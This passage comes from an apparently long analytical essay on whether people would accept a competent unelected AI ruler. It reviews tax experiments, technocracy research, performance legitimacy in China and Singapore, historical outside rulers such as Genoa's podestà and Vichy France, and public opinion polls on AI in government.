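People also paid more tax when they had a say. Of the 30 tokens they owed, they paid on average about 4 when chance picked the recipient, 8 when the most popular body took everything, and 11 or more under the other two systems. Engel's 2026 paper presents participation as a means to preferred results, but the original paper also concluded that a say has some value of its own. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Engel and colleagues point out that the effect of each system stayed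 the same after they accounted for whether participants approved of the likely winners. But every participant made a choice under all four systems, so this adjustment could not have changed the average differences between them. A more useful analysis predicts that a say would raise payments by 4 to 5 tokens even for someone who approved of none of the ten bodies. But such people must have been rare, because almost everyone was content to fund the Red Cross or the hospital.

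The comparison also favors participation, because the alternative was a lottery that might give the money to the army, and a competent ruler would choose better. In a pilot, the researchers had tried something closer to a competent ruler's choice by making the Red Cross, the most popular body in a preliminary survey, the default recipient. They report that its popularity masked the effects of having a say, so they switched to random selection. This was only a pilot, but it is probably the part of the study most relevant to an AI ruler, because it suggests that people may care less about having a say when somebody else already makes the choice they would have made.

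Outside the laboratory, the effects of participation are less consistent. *Voice and Punishment*, an online survey experiment in 50 countries, found that people viewed paying tax more favourably when they could tell the government how they wanted it spent. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* examined actual payments after a participatory budgeting programme, in which residents help to decide on public spending. The programme durably raised participants' belief in the government's legitimacy but not overall tax compliance, which rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among others. An AI with no party ties might avoid that split, unless one party had put it in power.

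Advertising good results doesn't reliably make people pay their taxes either. Engel and colleagues review trials in which taxpayers in Minnesota, Argentina, Switzerland and Israel were told what their taxes paid for. None of these trials raised payments, but similar letters had an effect in Norway and Britain.

### Support for decision-makers nobody elected

If people mostly want a say in order to get good decisions, some might prefer to leave the decisions to somebody competent. The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans dislike political debate and would be happy for government to work quietly in the background. In their view, these Americans get angry because they suspect politicians of serving themselves. About three in ten respondents to their national survey agreed that government would run better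 if unelected, independent experts made the decisions instead of politicians or the people.

People who think this way might find an AI attractive because it needs neither money nor re-election, although the company that built it may need money. But their attitude may be less settled than it appears. Engel and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by Michael Neblo and others in which people expressed a strong interest in political deliberation. Both findings could be true if people stay out of politics because they think it is rigged. In that case, a process they trusted would also satisfy them.

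Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani studied technocratic attitudes, meaning support for government by experts, in nine European democracies. They asked about the value of expertise, whether leaders should be more capable than ordinary citizens, and dislike of party politics. They identified a distinct group of citizens with these attitudes, which a German survey has linked to support for AI in politics. Like populists, these citizens distrust politicians, but populists want ordinary people rather than experts to have power.

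Survey questions that offer a choice between experts and politicians may create part of this support. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People’s preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, object that earlier research mostly assumed people want one group to decide alone. Participants in their two studies wanted to involve politicians, citizens and experts. They gave experts the most weight on technical issues and citizens the most weight on ideological ones. They thought experts contributed most to output legitimacy, citizens contributed most to input legitimacy, and politicians contributed least to input, throughput and output legitimacy.

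This is evidence that people would accept an AI with a narrow technical job, such as forecasting floods or managing a power grid, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an AI ruler. A ruler would also decide the ideological questions on which people want citizens to have the largest say, and it would decide which questions count as technical. Some people, for example, see whether to build a nuclear power station as a technical question, while others see it as an ideological one.

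### What a competent unelected ruler could expect

The lack of an election might do little to reduce people's acceptance of a single decision by such a ruler. The Swedish participants accepted rulings by experts about as readily as rulings by politicians. However, those experts worked for a local school agency in a democracy, where voters could replace the politicians who ran the system, and participants may have accepted the experts for that reason. None of these experiments tested decisions made without elected politicians in charge, as would be the case under an AI ruler.

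Competence should help an AI gain acceptance most where people want the same things. If an AI ended hospital queues, nearly everyone would get the outcome they wanted, and the experiments suggest that few would then ask how it had reached its decisions. But a decision on whether to ban begging or religious symbols would disappoint some people whichever way it went, however competent the AI. Under an elected government, those people can hope to win next time. Experiments on single decisions do not measure how much that hope matters, so they may make elections look less important than they are.

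An AI ruler could try to win over people who lose out from a decision by consulting them, and unlike a minister, it could talk with every citizen individually. In research on politicians' responsiveness, Esaiasson found that listening to people and explaining decisions did more for acceptance than following majority opinion. But listening and explaining helped only if citizens were convinced that the politicians had paid attention to them, and those who disliked the decision were hard to convince. The students in the Swedish class-money experiment likewise thought it fairer when experts let them discuss the choice first, but they were hardly more willing to accept the result.

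Whether an AI came to power lawfully and kept to the law might matter more than how competently it governed. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors* describes an earlier Chinese study in which lawfulness was the factor most strongly tied to police legitimacy, followed by fair distribution of police services, procedural justice, and, last, effectiveness. A study of police can't settle how people see a government, but this order fits Weber's emphasis on legality better than the idea that competence is enough.

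Public acceptance of an AI ruler would be tested most when its results got worse. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures may build long-term trust in authorities even if they do little to make people accept a particular decision. Such trust is close to what Easton called diffuse support, and in Tyler's theory it is what sustains a government when results are poor. An AI ruler that people accepted only for its results would have little such trust during a recession, a problem that unelected regimes relying on economic growth already face.

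## The historical record of rule by results and rule by outsiders

Many people have lived under governments that they could not vote out and that justified their power by their results. Many have also lived under rulers they saw as foreign. An AI ruler would probably fit both descriptions, so these governments are the closest precedents.

### Ruling by results in China and Singapore

In *Politics of Legitimacy*, the sociologist Dingxin Zhao distinguishes three grounds on which a state can claim legitimacy: the values it upholds, recognised processes such as competitive elections, and its ability to provide public goods (performance legitimacy). An earlier Chinese edition, *合法性的政治* (2017), adds that the ground a state relies on shapes what people expect of it.

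Zhao regards performance legitimacy as unstable by nature. A state that relies on it has made concrete promises, and breaking them calls its right to rule into question. If unemployment doubled in France, voters could replace the president and keep the constitution. In China, people who had accepted the Communist Party because of economic growth would have no other party to turn to, so a complaint about the economy could become a complaint about the regime. The idea is old in China. Emperors were supposed to hold the Mandate of Heaven only while they governed well, which is why they did the penance after floods that Weber described.

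China's recent history doesn't settle whether Zhao is right. In 1989, after a year of high inflation and public anger about corruption, students led a mass protest movement that the army crushed. Economic growth has since slowed from around 10% a year in the 2000s to around 5%, and the party has faced no comparable challenge. Performance legitimacy may be more durable than Zhao thinks, or the party may rely on nationalism, censorship and policing when growth is disappointing. China has not had a long depression, which would be a fuller test of the argument.

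The party can also survive failure by shifting blame, which an AI might be unable to do. In the 2015 Asian Barometer survey, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted the national government, but only 64% trusted local government. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) attributes this gap to the central government's strategy of presenting itself as virtuous and blaming corrupt local officials for distorting its policies. An AI that applied its own rules would have no local officials to blame. Exposing wrongdoing is also risky. Truex cites research by Wang and Dickson, who found that Xi Jinping's anti-corruption investigations signalled a commitment to clean government but also revealed how much corruption there was. An AI that published all its mistakes might run the same risk.

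Singapore is a milder case, because its government relies on results but also holds elections. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959, and it bases its claim to office mainly on prosperity, public housing and honest administration. Critics say it tilts elections in its favour through its influence over the press and constituency boundaries, but voters can still punish it. In 2011, amid complaints about housing costs, crowded trains and immigration, the PAP's share of the vote fell to 60%, its lowest since independence, and the foreign minister lost his seat. The government cut ministers' pay and built more flats, and in 2015 the PAP won about 70%. The PAP lost votes over poor results without the system of government being put in doubt, which fits Zhao's argument if elections gave the government some procedural legitimacy. An AI could get the same protection only by letting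 people vote on whether to keep it.

### How much of China's support is sincere

Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center questioned more than 31,000 people in China between 2003 and 2016 and concluded that they were happier with their government than ever. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* gives reasons to doubt that such satisfaction reflects performance. Truex writes that every survey he has seen with direct questions finds high support, but that people might not answer freely. When a stranger comes to the door to ask whether they trust the Communist Party, or they receive a link to a questionnaire on their phone, they cannot tell who will see their answers. Some may treat the survey as an exam with a correct answer. He and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys.

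A list experiment lets people express an opinion without stating it outright. Researchers show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% support Xi.

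Truex reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. It put support for Xi at 65–70%, compared with about 95% when the researchers asked directly. Just over half of respondents agreed that China's system of government was best, compared with 85–89% under direct questioning. Only 8% of those unwilling to protest against the government gave fear as their reason when asked directly. In the list version, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Some of them may support the government anyway, but the figure suggests that acquiescence is much more common in China than direct questions reveal.

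These estimates are uncertain. Robinson and Tannenberg found that about a quarter of their online respondents censored themselves, but other studies have found much less self-censorship or none. Most of this research uses online samples, which tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. List experiments also produce errors when people miscount or rush. In *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan tested the method on voter turnout, where they could check the true answers. Direct questions produced less error overall, even though some people lied about having voted. People have more reason to lie about Xi than about voting, so the result may be different in China. Truex judges that the party has broad support, but not the near-unanimous support it often claims.

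Even 65% would be high for most elected leaders, so an unelected government can apparently be popular with a majority. It is less clear whether results made it popular. According to Truex, some scholars credit the economy, and growth in a person's own income does predict support particularly well. Others credit Confucian traditions of obedience and hierarchy. If they are right, an equally competent ruler might be less popular in a country without those traditions. The government also controls much of what people can learn about its results, as an AI ruler might.

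Chinese citizens respond to having a say as well as to prosperity. Melanie Manion found that village elections increased trust in the lowest level of government, but mainly where villagers had a meaningful choice of candidates. But people who oppose an unelected government don't always want democracy. Jee and Zhang, also cited by Truex, found that about 42% of their respondents opposed the existing system, and that about half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. Many of these critics had good positions tied to the state and worried about losing them. Such people might consider another unelected ruler if it left their positions alone.

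### Outsiders who won acceptance

Chinese citizens regard the Communist Party as Chinese, but the sociologist Michael Hechter (2013) argues in *Alien Rule* that people can also accept rulers from outside, if those rulers govern effectively and fairly. For Hechter, effective government provides a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit the people's culture, and fair government follows procedural justice, which Tyler thought so important for the police. Hechter's cases include colonies and occupied countries, but also universities in receivership, merged companies and stepfamilies.

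Medieval Genoa is probably the most encouraging case for a supporter of AI rule. In the late twelfth century, when rival clans were fighting for control of the city, Genoa began to hire a *podestà*, a nobleman from elsewhere who served as judge, administrator and military commander, usually for a year. He brought his own judges and soldiers. He could not marry or do business in the city, and auditors examined his conduct when his term ended. *Building a State*, the economist Avner Greif's study of how Genoa rose from obscurity to become one of Europe's wealthiest cities, argues that the podestà kept the peace because he was strong enough to help one clan resist another but too weak to take over the city himself.

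The clans wanted an outsider, since any Genoese ruler would have belonged to one of the factions. An AI could appeal to a divided country for the same reason, since it has no relatives to promote or home district to favour. However, the podestà was an employee whom the Genoese chose, paid and sent home, and he was supposed to govern under the city's own statutes. His career is good evidence that people might accept an AI as a judge or administrator between hostile groups, but much weaker evidence that they might accept one that wrote the laws and stayed in power indefinitely.

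The Chinese Maritime Customs Service lasted much longer. It was an agency of the Chinese state, but from 1854 foreigners ran it, most prominently British officials. The historian Hans van de Ven writes in *Breaking with the Past* that, until the Service collapsed in 1952, it delivered between a third and a half of the revenue of China's central authorities. It also managed harbours, built lighthouses, surveyed the coast and funded a college for diplomats. In *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, he argues that it helped keep China together at critical moments.

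This is strong evidence that outsiders can be useful, but weaker evidence that people thought they had a right to their position. *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China* describes how the customs service grew out of China's defeat in the Opium Wars and remained closely tied to British interests. A merchant might have paid his duties because he thought the service honest or because he knew that foreign gunboats lay in the harbour, and the tax receipts would look the same in either case. In the 1920s Chinese nationalists campaigned for China to regain control of its tariffs, so efficient collection had not reconciled them to foreign control.

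### Colonies and empires

Hechter's comparison of Japan's two main colonies comes closer to testing his thesis. Koreans resisted Japanese rule more than the Taiwanese did. Hechter attributes the difference partly to fairer government in Taiwan and partly to the better opportunities Japan gave Taiwanese elites. But Korea had been an independent kingdom for centuries, whereas Japan took Taiwan from the Chinese empire. Koreans may therefore have had more to resent, however well Japan governed.

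The collapse of the European empires is weaker evidence against outside rule than it seems, because it doesn't show how people would have responded to a fair foreign ruler. Between 1945 and 1975 most of the colonies became independent, including many where colonial governments had built railways, courts and hospitals. But few of these governments would have passed Hechter's test of fairness. They seized land, used forced labour and kept the best posts for Europeans, so their subjects had good reasons to reject them besides their being foreign.

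The political scientist Adria Lawrence argues that many activists in the French empire first asked for equal rights within it and turned to independence where France refused. In her view, nationalism was therefore not an automatic response to colonial rule. An empire can meet a demand for equal rights by making its subjects citizens and letting them rise to its highest offices. An AI ruler could treat everyone equally, but it could not offer anyone a place among the rulers without giving up some of its power.

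### Occupied France and the dispute over Vichy

In 1940 Germany occupied northern and western France and left most of the south to a French government based at Vichy, under Marshal Philippe Pétain. The border between the two zones let researchers compare direct foreign rule with rule through native officials. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, argued that the border's exact route was locally arbitrary, so neighbouring communes (the smallest units of French local government) might have ended up on different sides almost by chance. If so, any sharp difference in resistance at the border was probably due to who governed.

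Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attributed this to co-optation, in which groups that received a share of power were less likely to resist. Violence was greater in areas dominated by groups that Vichy excluded. If they are right, a foreign ruler can reduce resistance by governing through local people, and an AI ruler might do the same with human officials.

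Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the line was not arbitrary, because Germany wanted to keep important railways. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler discussed his conditions with his generals, and General Alfred Jodl drew a line on a map that kept two major rail routes in German hands, one across central France to Nantes and the other from Tours through Bordeaux to Spain. As a result, the German zone had 2.5 to 4 times as much multiple-track railway near the line as the Vichy zone.

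These railways were also what the Resistance most wanted to destroy. In the four *départements* that both pairs of researchers studied, only 17% of communes had a double-track line, but 78% of the sabotage took place there. Kocher and Monteiro therefore compared communes with double-track lines only to each other, and did the same for communes without them. The table gives the average number of sabotage attacks per commune, using Ferwerda and Miller's own counts.

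| Distance from the border | Double-track railway? | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | Yes | 3.41 | 2.33 |
| Within 5 km | No | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Within 10 km | Yes | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Within 10 km | No | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Within 20 km | Yes | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Within 20 km | No | 0.10 | 0.15 |

None of the differences between the zones is distinguishable from zero, but communes with a major railway had many times more attacks than those without. The samples closest to the border are small, with only 31 railway communes within 5 km, so the comparison could miss a real effect of who governed.

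The timing causes a second problem. By Kocher and Monteiro's count, 95% of the recorded events happened after the Germans abolished the border in early 1943, and more than half after the Allied landings in June 1944. With the border gone, a group based in Vichy territory could travel a few kilometres and blow up a railway in the former German zone. The attack would count as resistance to German rule even though the attackers had been living under Vichy.

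Ferwerda and Miller answered in 2015 that many local factors had shaped the border. They also reported that resistance remained higher in the German zone after they controlled for the total length of railway track in each commune. According to Kocher and Monteiro, this analysis covered only attacks on railways and counted a kilometre of double track as two kilometres of single track. They object that a trunk line to the Atlantic was worth far more to the Resistance than two branch lines between villages. Their criticism seems right, and it removes most of the support the natural experiment gave the co-optation theory. It doesn't show that the theory is false, and Kocher and Monteiro don't claim to have established what caused the sabotage.

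Even a clear drop in attacks would not have shown that people thought Vichy had a right to govern. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* describes how a nationalistic population under occupation might acquiesce or actively collaborate, depending on domestic political rivalries and the international situation. In both zones, most French people never attacked a railway, for reasons that probably ranged from loyalty to Pétain to fear of reprisals.

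There is better evidence that a native leader's reputation helped the regime. Pétain commanded the French army at Verdun in 1916. The army rotated its regiments through the battle, so which ones served under him was close to random. *Heroes and Villains* uses intelligence files on 95,314 people to compare the regiments' home towns. Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain later produced 7% more collaborators. A widely admired person might similarly win an AI ruler some followers by endorsing it, whether or not it deserved them.

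### Where an AI would differ from these rulers

This history over-represents successes. Hechter wanted to explain how outsiders gain acceptance, so he needed cases in which they had, and scholars write about performance legitimacy in China and Singapore because both governments have delivered growth and survived. Concentrating on governments that people accepted leaves out rulers who delivered growth and fell anyway. Concentrating on competent governments is not a problem, since the question is how people would respond to a competent AI. Iran had one of the world's fastest-growing economies for much of the 1960s and early 1970s. Many Iranians also saw the Shah as a client of the United States, which had helped to restore his power in 1953, and a revolution overthrew him in 1979. Inflation, corruption and a brutal secret police contributed to his fall, so he was hardly a model of competence,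 but growth alone did not keep him in power.

People under human rulers have usually had some chance of leaving or rebelling, so their obedience is some evidence that they tolerated the rule. Genoa could decline to hire another podestà, and Singaporeans can emigrate. Even a harsh colonial government depended on local soldiers and clerks, who might stop obeying, so when a colony stayed quiet for decades the government had at least avoided driving them to revolt. Obedience to an AI that enforced its orders everywhere without human help would not be evidence of even this much. Such an AI would also face no threat of revolt, which is one of the pressures that have made human rulers govern well. Chinese emperors, for example, knew that rebels had overthrown earlier dynasties.

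Foreign rulers can also become less foreign by learning the language, marrying into local families and having children who know no other country, but this can take a very long time. The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century and adopted much of its culture, but when their dynasty was failing in the early twentieth century, revolutionaries still called them barbarians and demanded their expulsion. Their origins had mattered less while they governed successfully. If an AI ruler followed the same course, people might ignore for generations that it was a machine and then hold that against it in a crisis.

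An AI could not marry into the population or share its risks of illness and poverty, but it could speak every local language from the first day. Unless foreigners controlled it, it also would not rule for the benefit of another people, which is much of what colonial subjects resented. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so in most countries people's first objection to an AI ruler might be that it served a foreign power, rather than that it was a machine.

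## Opinion polls on AI in government

Published figures for public support for AI rule range from about 4% to over 50%, largely because pollsters ask people to imagine very different things. The lowest comes from a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs international online surveys called Global Dialogues. The highest comes from *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, in which Spain's IE University announced the results of a 2021 survey.

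Several other surveys fall in between. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports a result from 2019, and the university's *European Tech Insights 2024* includes a question about an app that votes. In *AI Suffrage*, Suter, Meckel and colleagues described a more powerful voting system to people in Greece, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. The polling firm Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute's Haskins Center asked young Americans about handing most policy to an AI, and Beliefnet reported their answers. The table ranks the questions by the share who said yes.

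| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | 1,103 people online in 69 countries | Which way of handling community decisions would you like most? (One option: an AI decides for you) | 3.7% |
| IE University, 2024 | Adults in ten European countries | Would you trust an AI app to vote for you? | 21.2% |
| IE University, 2019 | 2,500 adults in western Europe | Would you prefer an AI to politicians for important decisions about your country? | 25% |
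| Suter and colleagues | 6,043 internet users in four countries | Would you support an AI that works out citizens' views and votes for them? | 25% (Greece) to 39% (Singapore) |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | The same 1,103 people | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | 36.6% |
| Haskins Center | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | Should an advanced AI have authority to control most public policy decisions? | 41% |
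| IE University, 2021 | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Should your country have fewer members of parliament and give their seats to an AI? | 51% of Europeans |

### What respondents were agreeing to

The 3.7% is low partly because half of respondents (49.7%) preferred an AI that would help them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, roughly as a town council does, so most respondents did not want to delegate to anyone. Of the 12% who did, nearly a third chose the AI. A few people in any paid online survey click at random, and they may account for much of the 3.7%.

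The wording of IE's 2021 question probably raised support. According to NBC Washington, researchers asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, points out that people might have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament. The proposal also falls well short of rule by an AI, since the human members could outvote an AI that held only some of the seats.

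IE's figures don't include undecided people. In Britain, 31% were in favour and, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*, 69% were against. IE either didn't offer an undecided option or left those answers out of the percentages. In the four-country survey, between 18% and 27% answered "neither agree nor disagree". If a quarter of IE's European respondents had no real opinion and picked a side at random, fewer than 40% actually favoured the idea.

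The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. König puts Spanish support in 2021 at 65%, more than double the British figure. Three years later, IE described an app that uses data on people's political opinions to suggest candidates, and asked respondents whether they would trust it to vote for them. In Spain 10.5% said yes, a lower share than in any of the other nine countries except the UK (7.0%). Poles were the most willing, at 33.1%. Spaniards may have become less favourable to AI between the two surveys, but it seems just as likely that many had wanted fewer politicians in 2021.

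The apparent doubling of European support between 2019 and 2021 is no more reliable, because IE had changed the question. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes the first survey as asking whether people would prefer AI or politicians to make policy decisions, with no mention of a smaller parliament. About one in three Britons preferred AI in 2019, which was above the European average. Almost the same share backed the 2021 proposal, but that was far below the average.

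IE's next edition, *European Tech Insights 2025*, covers 3,010 adults in ten countries and has no question about AI in government. It does have one about competence, in which 90.3% chose a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes over a flawless AI boss. The result may not carry over to government, because people may want sympathy from a boss that they do not expect from a tax authority. Still, it shows that most people do not automatically prefer whoever makes the fewest mistakes.

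The Haskins Center poll needs careful interpretation because its sponsor, the Heartland Institute, had a message to promote. Heartland is a conservative and libertarian think tank that campaigns for free markets and smaller government. Donald Kendal, who directs the centre, said the results showed a dangerous trajectory for any society that values liberty. An organisation that wants to raise an alarm has reason to ask about the most alarming possibilities, and Heartland asked about AI control of the military, individual rights and the functions of the Supreme Court. Over a third of respondents supported AI control in each of these areas.

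The military question also mentioned a benefit. It proposed giving an AI authority over the world's largest armed forces specifically to reduce deaths in war, so some of the 35% who agreed may have been supporting that goal. The poll also covered only people under 40. In IE's 2024 survey, 34.8% of people aged 18 to 24 would trust an app to vote for them, compared with 8.8% of those over 65. Support for AI control of policy is therefore probably well below 41% among all American voters. The result is still notable, particularly because 55% of the young conservatives in the sample supported the proposal.

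### Trust in chatbots and in elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reported that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, describing the same research, instead reported that 58% of participants in the fourth round of surveys, held in 2025, trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

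The second account is almost certainly right. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes asking people how much they trusted or distrusted chatbots and faith or community leaders, then comparing the totals for each. The 2025 index also reports that 55% of people trust chatbots, with no comparison to anyone. The 58% is evidently another measure of this share that somebody later described as a comparison.

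More participants trusted chatbots than trusted elected officials, but the published totals do not show that a majority trusted chatbots more, because they do not include how many people trusted both. The share who trusted a chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted a chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both.

People can also trust a chatbot, as they trust a weather forecast, without feeling any duty to obey it. Their trust did not extend to the chatbots' makers either, as only about 34% trusted AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Few people would forget which company owned an AI that set taxes, though it is easy to forget while the same company's chatbot is helping with a recipe.

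The Global Dialogues also ask whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Only 38% agreed in the fourth round and 36.6% in 2026, although the organisation wrote in 2025 that the global public consistently thought AI could, and that agreement had risen slightly with each round.

Most of those who agreed still did not want an AI in charge, since only 3.7% of the 2026 participants chose to have one decide for their community. The two answers are compatible because a person can think an AI would do better than her representative and still want to decide for herself. She can also agree with Estlund that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule.

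Of all the questions in these polls, another from the 2026 round comes closest to describing a competent AI ruler. The organisation asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, then asked what it should never decide. 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Some participants probably still doubted the AI's accuracy, as people often do when a pollster tells them to assume something. The roughly one third who did not say "never" about the rules did not necessarily want an AI to make them.

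At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because the decisions affect humans, not the AI. This objection applies however well an AI might govern. Participants were more comfortable with an AI that applied rules made by people. A third (33.0%) would rather have an AI reach a quick answer under existing rules than go to a longer meeting in person.

The sample limits how far these figures can be generalised. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and the organisation recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds were under 35, and the sample as a whole was more urban and more active online than the general population. The 2025 index called its participants a representative sample of the globe, but the 2026 publication says, more accurately, that the survey is not a nationally representative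 poll. In most of these surveys, younger people are more open to AI in politics, so an older sample would probably have trusted chatbots less and objected even more to AI setting the rules.

### Helping politicians and replacing them

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking the same people about several uses of AI. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament and in government offices. *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025) reports the results for parliament, and *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) reports those for government offices. The table gives the average rating for each use, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

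| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support falls at every step in both countries. The last drop is much larger in the UK, where nearly four in five respondents gave the lowest possible rating to AI taking decisions in place of politicians. The wording may explain some of that drop. The question about helping parliamentarians mentioned "better decisions", while the question about replacing them mentioned no benefit and referred to "AI or robots", which may have made people think of science fiction. Support might have been higher if respondents had been asked about AI taking better decisions than politicians do.

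König found a similar pattern among 1,115 people in Germany. Respondents first read about real uses of AI and were asked to keep in mind that the technology would improve. They then rated their support for six uses on a five-point scale, from routine office work to an AI standing for election. Only routine office work scored above the middle of the scale. Support for letting an AI take politicians' decisions or stand for election was very low, although about 10% of respondents rated these uses 3 or higher.

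König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted. The answers made little difference to their views on AI in offices or as an aid to politicians, but they mattered for views on replacing politicians with AI. People who valued competing opinions and the chance to keep challenging decisions were less supportive of replacement, as were people with a populist idea of democracy, in which politics should carry out the single true will of the people. Support was higher among those who thought any way of satisfying people's preferences was fine.

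Wanting experts to govern did not make people more favourable to AI in König's survey or in any of the four countries that Suter and colleagues studied. This seems to conflict with the German evidence linking technocratic attitudes to support for AI in politics. Different measures may explain this, because König separated a preference for expert government from dislike of politicians, whereas many measures of technocratic attitudes combine the two.

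These results suggest that many supporters of AI in politics want it to give people what they ask for, rather than decide what is best for them. The voting system that Suter and colleagues described would do this by gathering data on everyone's political preferences and turning the proposals that matched the majority's views into law. An AI ruler that overrode the majority for the majority's own good might lose much of this support, even if its policies were better.

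Benefit decisions like the housing applicant's fall lower on the scale of authority, and people are more divided about them. In IE's 2024 survey, 12.4% of Europeans accepted fully automatic decisions on who gets welfare and how much, 46.2% accepted AI with human supervision, and 41.4% opposed using it at all. Opposition was much higher among British respondents, at 61.0%. IE's 2021 survey found that a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a civil servant for welfare or visa decisions. The later survey suggests that most people who accept AI in a benefits office want a human to supervise it, an option missing from a choice between an algorithm and a civil servant.

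In 2024, 86.5% of Europeans thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for such services. People may therefore object less to an AI's decisions if they have voted to let it make them, although it is easier to agree that governments should seek approval than to say what one would approve.

### Expectations of results and fairness

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, asked about AI in government in more detail in its 2025 survey. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) presents the results, averaged across member countries. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counted a rating of 6 or more as confident.

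| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keeping the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People had more faith in the results of government AI (its output legitimacy) than in its process (its throughput legitimacy). But the gap was only about ten points, and most people were not confident of any outcome. An AI ruler would therefore start with doubts about both its competence and its fairness, and good results might remove only the doubts about competence.

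While 35% of respondents expected fair treatment, another 35% were confident of none of the six outcomes. The OECD calls this second group "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them, because the group includes anyone who rated every outcome 5, the exact middle of the scale. For each outcome, about a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or said they did not know, so the group probably includes many people who were undecided.

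The group exceeded 40% in the UK, Norway and Estonia. Estonia has some of the most advanced digital public services in the world, so being used to digital government evidently does not guarantee confidence in AI. A notably larger share of people in Korea and Switzerland had positive expectations.

### Whether distrust of politicians explains support

Diego Rubio of IE University attributed the 2019 result to mistrust of governments and politicians, and Kendal explained the Haskins Center's figures similarly. However, surveys that measured both trust in government and attitudes to AI provide little evidence that the people who trust their government least are the keenest on AI. Japanese respondents who trusted their government were more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians, and in the UK trust made no difference. Suter and colleagues found that neither confidence in the government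 nor a low opinion of politicians' competence affected support for the voting system in any of their four countries. In the OECD survey, people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI.

Disillusioned voters may well favor a poll option that offers them fewer politicians, as perhaps happened in Spain, even if they don't want an AI to govern them. People who trust their government may support AI because they expect the government to control it. If so, they might not support an AI that replaced the government.

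Expecting good results from AI is a more consistent predictor of support. In all four countries, people who thought the AI voting system would produce better policies were more likely to support it, and in the UK and Japan, people who saw AI as beneficial were more willing to let it make political decisions. The causation could run in either direction, since someone who already likes the idea of AI in politics will probably also expect it to work. An AI that governed well could change what people believe about its results, but these surveys cannot show whether they would then become more supportive.

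### Opinions about a ruler nobody has known

Most people have had little reason to form an opinion about AI rule. In IE's 2024 survey, 60.9% of Europeans were not aware of their own government using AI to deliver public services. When asked about an AI ruler, some such people will picture a helpful chatbot and others a robot from a film, so the resulting percentage averages opinions about different things. Comparisons within one survey are more dependable, because the same people answer every question. In Germany, the UK and Japan, support is lower when the AI would have more authority, and this pattern is better evidence than any single percentage.

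People also change their minds about a policy once they have lived with it. Most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city before a trial in 2006, but after several months of lighter traffic they voted narrowly to keep it. An AI ruler might win over doubters in the same way if its results were as easy to see. However, Stockholm residents knew that the trial would end and that they would vote on the charge. People would have no such assurance under an AI ruler they could not remove, and later polls might be no easier to trust than polls about the Communist Party in China.

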